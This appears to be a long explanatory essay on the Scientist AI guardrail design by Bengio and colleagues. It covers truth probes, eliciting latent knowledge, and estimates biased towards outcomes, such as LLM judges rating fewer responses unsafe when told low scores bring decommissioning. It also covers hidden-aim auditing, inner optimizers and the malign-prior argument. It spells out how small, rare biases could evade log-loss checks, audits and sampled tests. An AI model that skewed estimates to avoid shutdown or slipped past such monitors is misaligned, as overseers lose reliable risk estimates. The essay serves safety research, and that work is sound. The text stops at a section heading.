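Bengio and colleagues define two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. They treat a record as a communication act unless it clearly meets the standard for a factual observation. A communication act is true if the source made the statement, even if the statement itself is false. One of their examples records that the Flat Earth Society's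 FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

The truth of the claim becomes an unobserved variable. Whenever the data include a record of somebody claiming x, the Explainer, which proposes relevant statements, must include "x is true". The Predictor must then give that statement a probability, and that probability affects how well the system predicts the record. Training can therefore adjust the Predictor's estimate of whether x is true, even though no record contains the answer. Users later phrase their questions as factual statements, without "somebody said".

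Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if people flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, and every copy would make the problem worse. They argue that with contextualized data, each copy would only teach the system more about the people who write such things.

In the hearing-loss example, contextualized records would supply clues to copying, such as identical sentences that ten sites published within an hour of each other, but the estimator has to use those clues. It could still treat ten perfectly labelled records as independent and multiply the odds by 4 ten times.

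The developers must also decide which records count as factual. The 2026 technical paper sets requirements for this sorting but gives no algorithm. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the idea, classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. LawZero, however, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although people know it from scientific papers. That choice is safe, but training treats factual records as certain, so a false statement recorded as fact would do more damage than a false claim with a source attached. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional sorting errors and recommend checks on data quality and more frequent abstention where safety is at stake.

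### What the remedy assumes

Contextualization does not guarantee that the variable labelled "x is true" tracks whether x is true. Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions, which they describe as premises for experiments to validate.

One assumption is that, with enough data, the most probable explanations will give a central role to facts about the world. They offer three arguments for it:

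- Facts usually come earlier in the causal chain. People tend to say that a compound is toxic because it is toxic and somebody noticed.
- One fact can explain many records. The toxicity of a compound accounts for laboratory reports, warning labels and complaints in several languages, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.
- Facts constrain one another. Two people can contradict each other and both records will be accurate, but the compound cannot be both toxic and harmless at the same dose.

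The causal argument has a weakness, because facts affect text through what people believe. Suppose ten writers each independently repeat a claim with probability 0.9 if people widely believe it and 0.1 if they don't, and suppose people come to believe 80% of true claims. The probability that all ten repeat the claim is 0.35 if people believe it and 0.28 if it is true. A variable that means "people believe x" therefore predicts what the writers say better than one that means "x is true", and training could attach the label "x is true" to either.

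Evidence that doesn't depend on people's beliefs favours the factual meaning. Actual hearing loss explains the results of patients' hearing tests, but a widespread belief that a drug causes hearing loss does not. The assumption is most plausible in fields with plenty of measurements, and least plausible where nearly all the evidence is testimony.

The other assumption is that statements keep their intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor never confidently rule out the intended reading of a question unless the data logically justify it. If a question is ambiguous, the ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer.

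They point out that language models already handle meaning well, and that people build new sentences from familiar words, so a network can interpret statements it has never seen. They also argue that a variable's meaning is constrained by everything it has to fit: paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, measurements and claims by many authors. A variable whose meaning deviated from the intended one would fit some of these badly, and describing the deviation would take extra bits. But they concede that skill with language does not by itself ensure that a factual statement refers to what people intend.

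When someone at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the unobserved variables might drift, and that he could not completely rule this out. He suggested checking their meanings against those an ordinary language model would assign. This would catch an idiosyncratic meaning, but it could miss a drift from "true" to "widely believed", because the ordinary model also learned from what people write.

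### The proposed tests

For the assumption about facts, Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the Explainer's proposals and comparing the system's answers to factual and reported versions of the same claim. For the assumption about meaning, they propose several kinds of test with closely matched statements. Applied to the drug, these might look as follows:

| Test | Statements to compare | Failure it would reveal |
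|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or translation | "The drug causes hearing loss" and "the drug damages hearing" | The answers differ |
| Contradiction | "The drug causes hearing loss" and "the drug does not cause hearing loss" | The probabilities do not add up to one |
| Entailment | "The drug causes deafness" and "the drug causes hearing loss" | The stronger claim is more probable |
| Factual and reported wording | "The drug causes hearing loss" and "ten sites reported that the drug causes hearing loss" | The claim gets the probability of the report |

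They also propose testing factual wording in fields where the training data consist mostly of claims.

Most of these tests measure consistency, so an estimator of popular belief could pass them. People who believe that a drug damages hearing will usually accept a paraphrase of that claim and reject its opposite. The pair that words a claim as a fact and as a report is more informative, because it can be certain that the claim was reported even when the claim itself is improbable. But an estimator that gave different answers to the two might still be estimating what most experts believe when given the factual wording. Testers need to know the correct answer to detect that.

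The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves stress-testing these assumptions to future work. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch, but they say that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide comparative evidence. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

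### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may infer the truth and still output something else. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. It is hard to train a network to output what it has inferred when people can check only some of its answers.

Suppose developers train a network on the files of 1,000 drug trials, using experts' verdicts on safety as the correct answers. The network could learn to report its own inference from the patient data, or to predict what an expert would conclude from the files. If the experts were right about every trial, both methods would score 100%. If they were wrong about 20 trials, a network that always inferred the truth would score 98%, while one that predicted the experts perfectly would still score 100%.

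Suppose a company falsifies the files of a new trial in a way that would deceive an expert but leaves statistical traces the network can detect. The two methods then give opposite answers, and nothing in the training data favoured the honest method.

Bengio and colleagues say that their design partly addresses the problem. The Predictor trains on experts' verdicts only as claims, never as facts. Its unobserved variables are statements in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly. The training objective is also meant to penalise inconsistent explanations. They acknowledge that the network could still hold information that does not appear in any statement.

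In his talk, Bengio makes a more limited claim. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", trained only on statements whose truth is certain. He argues that with enough data and computation, its confident answers will be correct, though it may fail to reveal something it could deduce. Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so he converts them into questions about the posterior that do, such as whether the probability of harm lies between 0.9 and 0.95.

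If this holds, a guardrail can be safe without a full solution, because it can block an action when the answer is "unknown". But the argument requires that the network can learn the difference between truth and expert opinion from its factual training examples. Experts are most often right about proofs and direct measurements, so a network that predicted expert opinion would also do well on them. It could then be confidently wrong in cases where experts would be too.

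### Searching for truth by consistency

Some researchers have tried to find what a network has inferred by reading its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed one such method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It appends "yes" to one copy of a question and "no" to another, and records the activations for both. Without using any correct answers, it then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability that the appended answer is right.

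Write p⁺ for the probe's probability when the answer is "yes" and p⁻ for its probability when the answer is "no". Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Across ten datasets, the probes were more accurate than the language model's direct answers.

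Many properties besides truth satisfy this condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that any feature that divides questions into two groups can reach the minimum. For example, a probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters and do the reverse for the rest, which would make both terms zero for every question.

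In practice, a linear probe on the activations can find only features that the network represents linearly, and letter counts may not be among them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments with features that a language model would represent. When they added a character's opinion to the prompt, the method could find whether an answer agreed with the character instead of whether it was correct. Inserting irrelevant words into the text had a similar effect.

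The condition does not specify which end of the probe's scale means "true", because exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the formula unchanged. Researchers usually try both directions and report the more accurate one, which still requires knowing some correct answers.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained language model can predict from one another. The score for a set of labels adds up the log probability of each label given all the other labelled examples, multiplies the total by a constant, and subtracts a penalty for contradictions.

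The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the result. These are the accuracies on three tasks:

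| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Fine-tuning on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgments for the last.

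The result on misconceptions is encouraging for a Scientist AI, since the method separated truth from some things people commonly say. But many texts correct popular misconceptions, so the model may have learned the right answers from those texts. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the Llama models they used, so they could not rule out that it contained the test questions.

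The method also depends on the associations the model has already learned. In one test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to associate the sun with quality, and the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory that fits this failure, in which such methods favour behaviour that has a short description under the pretrained model. If "what educated people believe" has a shorter description than "what is true", the methods will favour educated opinion.

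In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for several methods of this kind, including contrast-consistent search and a method related to internal coherence maximization that needs less computation. They first added misleading features to pairs of mathematics solutions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Adding a note that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

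The next experiment used political statements from a fact-checking website, with a prompt instructing the model to judge whether each was factually correct. All but one family of methods still produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, apparently because the political difference was more prominent in the model.

The methods also gave confident answers to questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which should have received scores near the middle of the scale. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that scores for the value judgments varied just as much. No method that worked without correct labels for these tasks reached 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well.

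One comparison supports using known answers, even easy ones. Canavan and colleagues tested how well different methods separated malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe example scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. But the same approach reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

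Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in use, because people turn to these methods when they lack the correct answers that would reveal the error.

### Truth probes

Researchers can also train a probe on statements they have labelled true or false. The labels rule out arbitrary features that don't match truth on the training examples, but the probe may still rely on a property that coincides with truth only on those examples.

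Negation is a clear example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that classified simple factual statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer of a network onwards. On negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe would do this if it had learned that "Paris" goes with "France" and ignored the word "not". Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

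*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on several kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics. The probes transferred well between most of these kinds, but failed on lies that flatter the user and on lies in a setting that reverses the usual expectations about honesty. Flattery resembles the failure that eliciting latent knowledge is meant to prevent, because the network outputs what a person wants to hear. The further training that turns a language model into an assistant moved the internal representation of flattering lies even further from that of other falsehoods.

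There is some evidence that networks represent popular belief and truth separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people accepted in some past era with false statements that they did not. The activation direction that separated these two groups was almost perpendicular to the one that separated true statements from false ones. So a probe for truth does not necessarily detect popular belief, at least for errors that later writers have corrected. The researchers caution that their truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

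High average scores can also hide errors that would matter in a guardrail. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on a language model and used it as a probe on 15 fine-tuned versions. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements. But at a threshold where only 1% of false statements passed as true, the probe recognised a median of 50% of the true ones. If only one claim in a hundred were true, about two-thirds of the claims that passed would be false.

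### Questions that text cannot answer

To distinguish an estimator of truth from an estimator of opinion, testers need questions on which common opinion is wrong. Suppose common opinion is correct on 980 of 1,000 test questions. An estimator that always follows it will score 98% but get the other 20 questions wrong. Testers should collect many questions like those 20 and report the results on them separately.

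Some of these questions should have answers that no text contains. A laboratory could measure the toxicity of several hundred new compounds and withhold the results until the estimator had answered. Others should have answers that the available text contradicts. Testers could choose published findings that later measurements overturned, then remove every mention of the correction from the training data but keep older measurements that conflicted with the findings. An estimator that weighed those measurements properly would rate each finding as less likely to be true than its authors did.

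Developers could test for the copying error more directly by planting a false claim in the training text of several otherwise identical networks, with a different number of copies in each. If the estimator discounts repeated copies, its answer should barely change as their number grows. If it treats each copy as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, its estimate for a claim with a prior of 1% will rise to 4% with one copy, 39% with three and 91% with five.

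Direct measurements can also go into the training data, but they may not be enough to overcome a large counting error. If a study of patients' hearing is right 95% of the time and finds no effect from the drug, its result divides the odds that the drug causes hearing loss by 19. If the ten news sites copied one another, the correct probability falls from about 4% to 0.2%. An estimator that counted them as independent falls only from 99.99% to 99.8%, and it would need four independent studies with the same result to fall below 10%. It is therefore worth keeping some measurements out of training to test whether the estimator has counted its sources correctly.

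Nobody can directly measure some of the facts a guardrail depends on, such as a person's intentions, but testers can create cases where they know the answer. For instance, they could ask volunteers to write persuasive messages, secretly give half of the volunteers a deceptive aim, and check which messages the estimator labels deceptive.

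## Estimates that lean towards an outcome

Suppose a hospital's guardrail stops a treatment when the estimated risk of injury reaches 1%. If the estimator gives a lower figure because a higher one would stop the treatment, the estimate has an outcome-directed bias. This is an error that depends on what the estimate would bring about, not on the evidence. In log odds:

estimated log odds = log odds that the evidence supports + b

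Here b depends on the consequences of releasing the estimate. A tester would check whether b is zero by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only those consequences.

### How it differs from other errors

Random errors are unrelated to an estimate's consequences, so they push some estimates up and others down. Misspecification can push many estimates in the same direction. If no hypothesis allows for a drug's interaction with alcohol, the system will underestimate the harm to drinkers, but it would give the same low figure if nobody were going to act on it. An estimator without the computing power to follow a complicated chain of reactions would make the same kind of error. These errors can do as much damage as an outcome-directed bias, but a test that varied only the estimates' consequences would miss them.

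An honest estimator may still predict the consequences of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to do this because a guardrail needs such forecasts. They treat the release of an answer as an event in the world and require that adding this event to a query change only the probabilities of later events. For example, adding that the system has announced a risk of 0.9% should raise the probability that the doctor continues the treatment, but it should not change the probability that the patient already has a kidney disorder.

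The guardrail's decision also depends on consequences, because its purpose is to block harmful outputs. But the decision follows a rule that developers state openly and others can inspect, whereas a biased estimate changes the number the rule is applied to.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a preference that developers could build into a classifier. A classifier trained to maximise log likelihood favours no class, but one trained with double weight on a class favours that class. Doubling the weight on "harmless" halves the estimated odds of harm, so the classifier estimates a 4% risk as about 2%. It would give the same estimate regardless of the consequences, so a tester would have to examine the training objective to find the preference.

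### A guardrail that lets the treatment through

Suppose an AI agent at the hospital proposes a dosing schedule for a patient who may have an undiagnosed kidney disorder. The schedule will injure the patient if the patient has the disorder and is safe otherwise. Given the patient's records, the correct risk of injury is 4%, but the estimator's likelihood for the disorder is too low by a factor of 4.6.

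| Hypothesis | Prior | Correct likelihood | Exact posterior | Biased likelihood | Estimator's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0109 | 0.009 |
| No disorder | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.991 |

The estimated risk of 0.9% is below the 1% limit, so the guardrail releases the schedule. A faithful sampler reproduces the factor of 4.6, so the log ratio is 1.42 for both hypotheses and the agreement check passes.

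In LawZero's 2026 design, only the estimator has to be neutral, so no other component would correct this bias. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio said the next step after the guardrail was an agent built on the same predictor. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, so a biased predictor would also influence which actions the agent chose.

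The guardrail in the 2026 technical paper compares two estimates instead of using a fixed limit. It subtracts the log odds of harm if the system withholds an answer from the log odds if the system releases it, and blocks the answer when the difference reaches a threshold. If the patient's risk without the schedule is 0.5%, the correct difference is 2.12 and the biased one is 0.59. The biased difference is below 0.70, the threshold that matches the 1% limit, so the guardrail would still release the schedule. A bias that lowered both log odds equally would cancel out, so the comparison protects against a general tendency to understate harm, but not against a bias that applies only when the system releases the answer.

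### Why average accuracy hardly changes

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the estimator gave to what happened. On a query where the true risk is 4% and the estimate is 0.9%, the bias raises the expected loss by

0.04 × log(0.04/0.009) + 0.96 × log(0.96/0.991) ≈ 0.029 nats

If this happens on one query in 10,000, the average loss rises by about 0.000003 nats, which aggregate measures of accuracy will hardly register.

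Counting injuries would not make the bias obvious either. Of a million queries, 100 would be affected, and those 100 would involve about four injuries in total, while the estimator predicted one. If the average risk over all the queries were 1%, there would be around 10,000 injuries, and chance alone would shift that total by about 100 in either direction. The three extra injuries would be noticeable only to someone who already knew which queries to examine.

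### Training signals that depend on consequences

The most direct way to bias an estimator towards an outcome is to reward it for the effects of its answers, for example by training it on users' approval or on how many treatments go ahead. Bengio and colleagues forbid any such signal in the training objective, the rule that updates the network and the choice of which saved version to keep.

The last of these is easy to overlook, because selection can produce a bias even if each version's training was neutral. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a guardrail. The versions' estimates of how much releasing an output raises the log odds of harm vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 nats. Because customers complain about blocked outputs, the developers keep the version that blocks the fewest. Its estimate will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.5 nats, below the average.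 That divides the estimated odds of harm by about 4.5, which is nearly the whole bias in the hospital example.

Selecting versions for their accuracy after release can cause a similar problem, since a version may score well partly because its predictions changed what happened. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to choose between versions using only measurements on the fixed training data. But they allow a later system's training data to include the observed effects of an earlier system's predictions, as ordinary records.

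### An optimizer inside the network

A network might also acquire a bias that no training signal rewarded. For example, it might contain an inner optimizer, a procedure that searches for outputs that achieve some aim. The network could predict accurately on almost every query, so that training left the optimizer in place, but bias the few estimates that affected that aim.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous inner optimizer would have to either reveal itself in the system's written explanations, where auditors might find it, or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which would raise the training loss. They argue that training is very unlikely to arrive at such a pattern, but this claim needs separate examination.

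They argue that a chain of reasoning cannot be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion "for free", because the training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities. But the penalty could be small. Suppose an injury requires five conditions, each with a probability of 52.5% given the ones before it. The risk is then 4%. If the estimator lowers each probability to 39%, the risk falls to 0.9%. The five answers are consistent, and a reviewer might not find any of them strange. Together they add about 0.19 nats to the expected loss on that query, or 0.00002 nats averaged over all queries if one in 10,000 is affected.

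The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which would make plans that require memory harder to carry out. Bengio and colleagues count this as a further safeguard. But a network could apply the same rule to every query without memory. For example, it could lower its risk estimate whenever the text shows that a high estimate would stop a treatment.

### Data or a prior chosen to steer

Someone could also bias the system just by choosing what data the networks learn from. In the hospital example, suppose the full records include two reports that each favour the disorder by a factor of 2.1. Removing both before training lowers the estimated risk from 4% to 0.9%, even though every remaining record is true.

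Labelling each claim with its source does not solve this, because a missing report has no label. A system could in principle allow for someone having selected its data, since the formal model of Bengio and colleagues includes the process that decides which statements enter the dataset. But it would need evidence of the selection, such as gaps in a numbered series of reports.

The choice of prior can also steer the estimate. A description language that needs 2.2 more bits to state the disorder would reduce the disorder's odds by the same factor of 4.6, and choosing that language could look like a technical detail.

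In both cases the exact posterior P_n is biased, so a perfect estimator would reproduce the bias and the training objective would be zero. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and they leave deliberate steering outside their analysis. They think it would be difficult to select data that causes a particular effect, and that such a selection is very unlikely to happen by accident.

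Their formal definition of neutrality would not expose a steered prior. It requires the estimator's answers to stay the same when one swaps future events that the prior treats as equivalent. They prove that P_n meets this condition for any prior, including one that makes injury less probable than it should be.

### Hypotheses that contain a strategic agent

A prior can be biased without anyone intending it. The best-known argument for this concerns the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It covers every computer program that could have produced the data and, like the Scientist AI's prior, halves the weight for each extra bit of length.

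In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of these programs could manipulate the predictions. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument at length. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve in it.
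2. Its inhabitants may realise that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe is one of the programs in that prior.
3. They make part of their universe produce the data that those people observe. Their program then predicts well and keeps its posterior probability.
4. When an important decision comes up, they change the output to influence it.

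To predict what a particular camera will record, an honest program has to describe the laws of physics and then use many bits to pick out that camera from everything else in the universe, so it may not be much shorter than a program that simulates a civilisation. The simulated civilisation can aim at whatever data people use for important decisions. Christiano guessed that programs that simulate civilisations might hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's relevant weight, which is a lot compared with that of most single programs.

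The posterior weight that strategic hypotheses need to do harm depends on whether they lower or raise the risk estimate. Suppose the honest hypotheses give the dosing schedule a risk of 4% and the strategic ones give it a risk of zero. The strategic hypotheses would need 77.5% of the posterior to bring the average down to 0.9% and get the schedule released. Raising the estimate takes far less weight. If the honest risk were 0.5%, strategic hypotheses that predicted certain injury would need only about 0.5% of the posterior to reach the 1% limit and block the treatment with a false alarm. Getting the schedule released would be even harder if the guardrail used the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis instead of the average.

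### Whether such hypotheses would dominate

The 2025 Scientist AI paper gives two reasons why hypotheses with a hidden agenda should have little weight. Describing the agenda takes extra bits, and ten extra bits cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. Pursuing the agenda also leaves less computation for predicting the data, so the predictions should get worse. The paper adds that the threat needs more research. If the factor of 1,024 is right and hypotheses with a hidden agenda are otherwise equal to honest ones, they would lower the estimated risk only from 4% to 3.996%.

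The main reply to the first reason is that the description doesn't need to include the agenda. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a version by Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory. Suppose the real universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws but different starting conditions. Describing either the real planet or a simulated copy then requires the laws, the starting conditions of the relevant universe and a location within it. The simulators and their aims develop from the laws, just as people did, so they add nothing to the length. Wei Dai argues that if the simulators ran a trillion copies, the copies would together far outweigh the real planet.

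Wyeth concludes that the issue depends on whether describing the simulators' physics takes more bits than locating one planet in the real universe and the predictor on it. Specifying the location takes fewer bits with the simulators, because they would copy only planets where someone makes decisions.

The second reason, lost accuracy, is weak for the universal prior, which ignores how long a program takes to run, so the simulators could compute the correct data for as long as they liked. It is stronger for a real Scientist AI, because a network of limited size cannot simulate a universe with a civilisation in it and would tend to underestimate the likelihood of such a hypothesis. A commenter on Wyeth's post worries that a search for efficient programs could find one that is a good general predictor and has goals of its own. The problem would then resemble that of an inner optimizer and would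 not require a simulated universe.

Critics have raised several other difficulties:

- The universal prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it exactly. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that agents inside a program therefore could not work out what its users will predict. They might still manage with an approximation.
- The simulated agents cannot observe which part of their universe the program reads out as its prediction. Christiano answers that they could try many possible places. Few of the attempts would work, but few programs happen to read out a particular camera either.
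- The simulators would have to care about other universes, evolve fairly early and have enormous computing power. Wyeth lists all of these as obstacles.
- Waiting has a cost. A hypothesis that gives a 10% chance of interference at each important decision loses 99.5% of its likelihood after 50 decisions without any. Wei Dai replies that the simulators could keep starting new copies from the latest observations.

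Wyeth thinks the argument is not obviously flawed, but that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems a fair reading of the debate, in which nobody has calculated the relevant description lengths.

Solomonoff's theory does limit how much accuracy a predictor can lose to such hypotheses. Over its whole lifetime, a predictor that uses the universal prior loses at most about as many bits as it takes to describe the true process. Another commenter on Wyeth's post relies on a version of this bound for programs with limited running time, and someone replies that a program with goals could wait as long as necessary before making a false prediction. The hospital example supports the reply. Each affected query adds 0.042 bits of loss, so a bound of 1,000 bits would allow nearly 24,000 of them.

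A Scientist AI's hypotheses can also describe strategic agents in plain words, such as "Someone is supplying accurate records and will falsify them later." Bengio and colleagues argue that such hypotheses make the guardrail safer. If the evidence supported one, it would appear in the system's explanations and raise the estimated risk, because it predicts harm. This works when the hypothesis correctly describes a dangerous agent in the real world. In Christiano's argument, however, the agents control what the hypothesis predicts, and they would make it predict that the treatment is safe.

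### Judgments with stated consequences

Researchers have begun to test whether language models change a judgment when they learn what it will cause. *Context Over Content* (2026) examined models that judge whether other models' responses are safe. When the researchers added to the prompt that low scores would lead to decommissioning, the judges labelled fewer of the same responses unsafe. The share fell by about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points on average, and in the most extreme case from 33.1% to 23.3%. The effect appeared in three models of different types, with 32, 72 and 671 billion parameters.

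An outcome-directed bias would produce this pattern, but there is another explanation. A judge that has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" may require more certainty before answering "unsafe" if a wrong "unsafe" would have serious results, even though its estimate of the risk stays the same. A Scientist AI returns a probability, so a test on it would avoid this ambiguity. The experiment also used language models trained differently from the way Bengio and colleagues propose. It is therefore a warning for developers who want to build a guardrail from an existing language model, but only weak evidence about a Predictor trained from scratch.

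Judges are also unstable for reasons unrelated to consequences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests that changed the judges' input in different ways. Averaged over the tests, the median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain. A fall of 3 points after a statement about decommissioning could therefore come from a general sensitivity to added text. The paper warns against relying on statistical significance, because even a few changed verdicts are significant for a judge that otherwise gives identical verdicts on repeated runs. It counts a change as a bias only if it exceeds a set margin. The median 2026 judge was biased in six of the twelve tests with a margin of 0.02 and in three with a margin of 0.10.

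The judges' written reasoning in *Context Over Content* did not reveal the effect, as none of them explicitly acknowledged the stated stakes. Similarly, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges often changed their verdicts in response to cues about a text's source, its date or the people involved, without mentioning the cue. The changes were larger for creative writing than for factual answers. Auditors who look for bias in an estimator's explanations could easily miss it.

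### Varying only the consequence

Testers could ask a Scientist AI for the probability that the patient has the kidney disorder, and vary what they say about how the answer will be used. One version might say that the treatment will be stopped if the probability is above 1%, and another that it will be started. A third could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to measure the effect of extra text. The answers should agree, because the patient's condition is the same in every version.

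The statement must not itself provide evidence about the outcome. If a hospital stops treatment at 1%, the estimator might reasonably infer that doctors there have seen injuries. Testers can prevent this by adding that a coin toss decided the policy.

Finding a rare bias takes many queries. If the bias affects one query in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random queries has about a 10% chance of including an affected one, and testers would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance. They can do better by focusing on consequences that seem likely to matter, such as shutting down an AI system, but they may not guess the right ones. The estimator might also ignore the statement in the query and respond to what it infers about its real use, in which case all the versions would get the same biased answer.

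### Planting biases to test the audit

An audit that finds no bias is informative only if it would have found one had it existed. Developers can test this by giving some models a hidden aim and asking auditors who do not know the aim to find it.

Researchers at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, including flaws that its training had not rewarded it for exploiting, and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, discovered its aim by testing its behaviour, analysing its internal activity and searching the data. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. Since all four teams studied the same model, the result is better evidence of the value of access than of how often audits succeed.

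With more models, developers could estimate a detection rate and use it to interpret a clean result. Suppose an audit finds 75% of biases and never raises a false alarm. If the probability of a bias was 10% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 2.7%. A high detection rate takes many trials to establish. Auditors who found all 20 planted biases could be 95% confident only that their detection rate for biases of that kind was above 86%.

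For a likelihood estimator, the planted biases should include small and rare ones. Developers could make separate copies of the estimator that divide the odds of harm by 4.6 on one query in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and see how rare the bias must be before auditors miss it. They could also remove a few reports from another copy's training data to see whether auditors notice that the dataset was steered.

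These results apply to naturally arising biases only if those biases are similar to planted ones. People plant the biases they can think of, and training a model to have them may leave traces that a naturally arising bias would not. A capable model might also behave differently when it recognises an audit, so good behaviour during an audit is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Inspecting internal activity

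Researchers could look inside the network to see whether consequences influence its answers. Finding that it represents consequences would prove little, since an honest Predictor must do so to forecast them. They would need to show that this information changes an answer it should not affect.

Researchers could run the kidney question twice, with opposite statements about what the answer will cause, and record the activations each time. They could then copy parts of the second run's activations into the first run. If copying the part that represents the consequence changed the estimated probability of the disorder, they would have found a path by which the consequence biases the estimate. A truth probe might add evidence by showing that the network represents a higher risk than it outputs.

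If the search fails, the network might still represent the consequence in a form the researchers did not recognise, or spread it over many parts that each have little effect. Inspection also cannot reveal a bias in P_n. If someone removed two reports from the data, for example, the network would still calculate correctly from what remained.

### Records of the training process

Training records can show whether anyone rewarded the estimator for its effects. An auditor would examine the training objective, the code that updates the network, the source of every training example and the reason for keeping each saved version. The records must also cover discarded versions. If the developers kept records of only the final guardrail from the earlier example, an auditor would see one neutral training run and no sign that they had picked the most lenient of 100 versions.

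Records are the strongest evidence against a direct reward for consequences, but they are weak evidence about an inner optimizer, which could arise under a neutral objective. Bengio and colleagues also have a stricter, mathematical version of the requirement, which they acknowledge is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

To detect steering through the data, auditors need to know what data the developers left out and why. They could also have a second group independently collect data on the same question, then compare the resulting posteriors. To detect steering through the prior, they could check whether the guardrail makes the same decision under several description languages chosen before anyone sees the results.

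## The argument that training will not produce such estimates

Training records can show that nobody rewarded an estimator for its effects, but an outcome-directed bias might still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this possibility with a mathematical argument in their 2026 technical paper. They argue that if training never uses the consequences of predictions, it will almost never produce a Predictor that causes serious harm. The argument makes three claims:

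- Serious harm takes coordination. To let a harmful plan through, a Predictor has to underestimate risk on many queries, or by a very large amount.
- Coordinated errors are rare. Among Predictors that are equally far from P_n overall, few make their errors in just the places that would help such a plan.
- Training has no reason to favour those few.

The need for coordination limits what the argument covers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, excludes one-off honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The hospital's wrong dosing estimate could injure a patient on its own, so the argument provides little assurance against it.

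### Training without consequences

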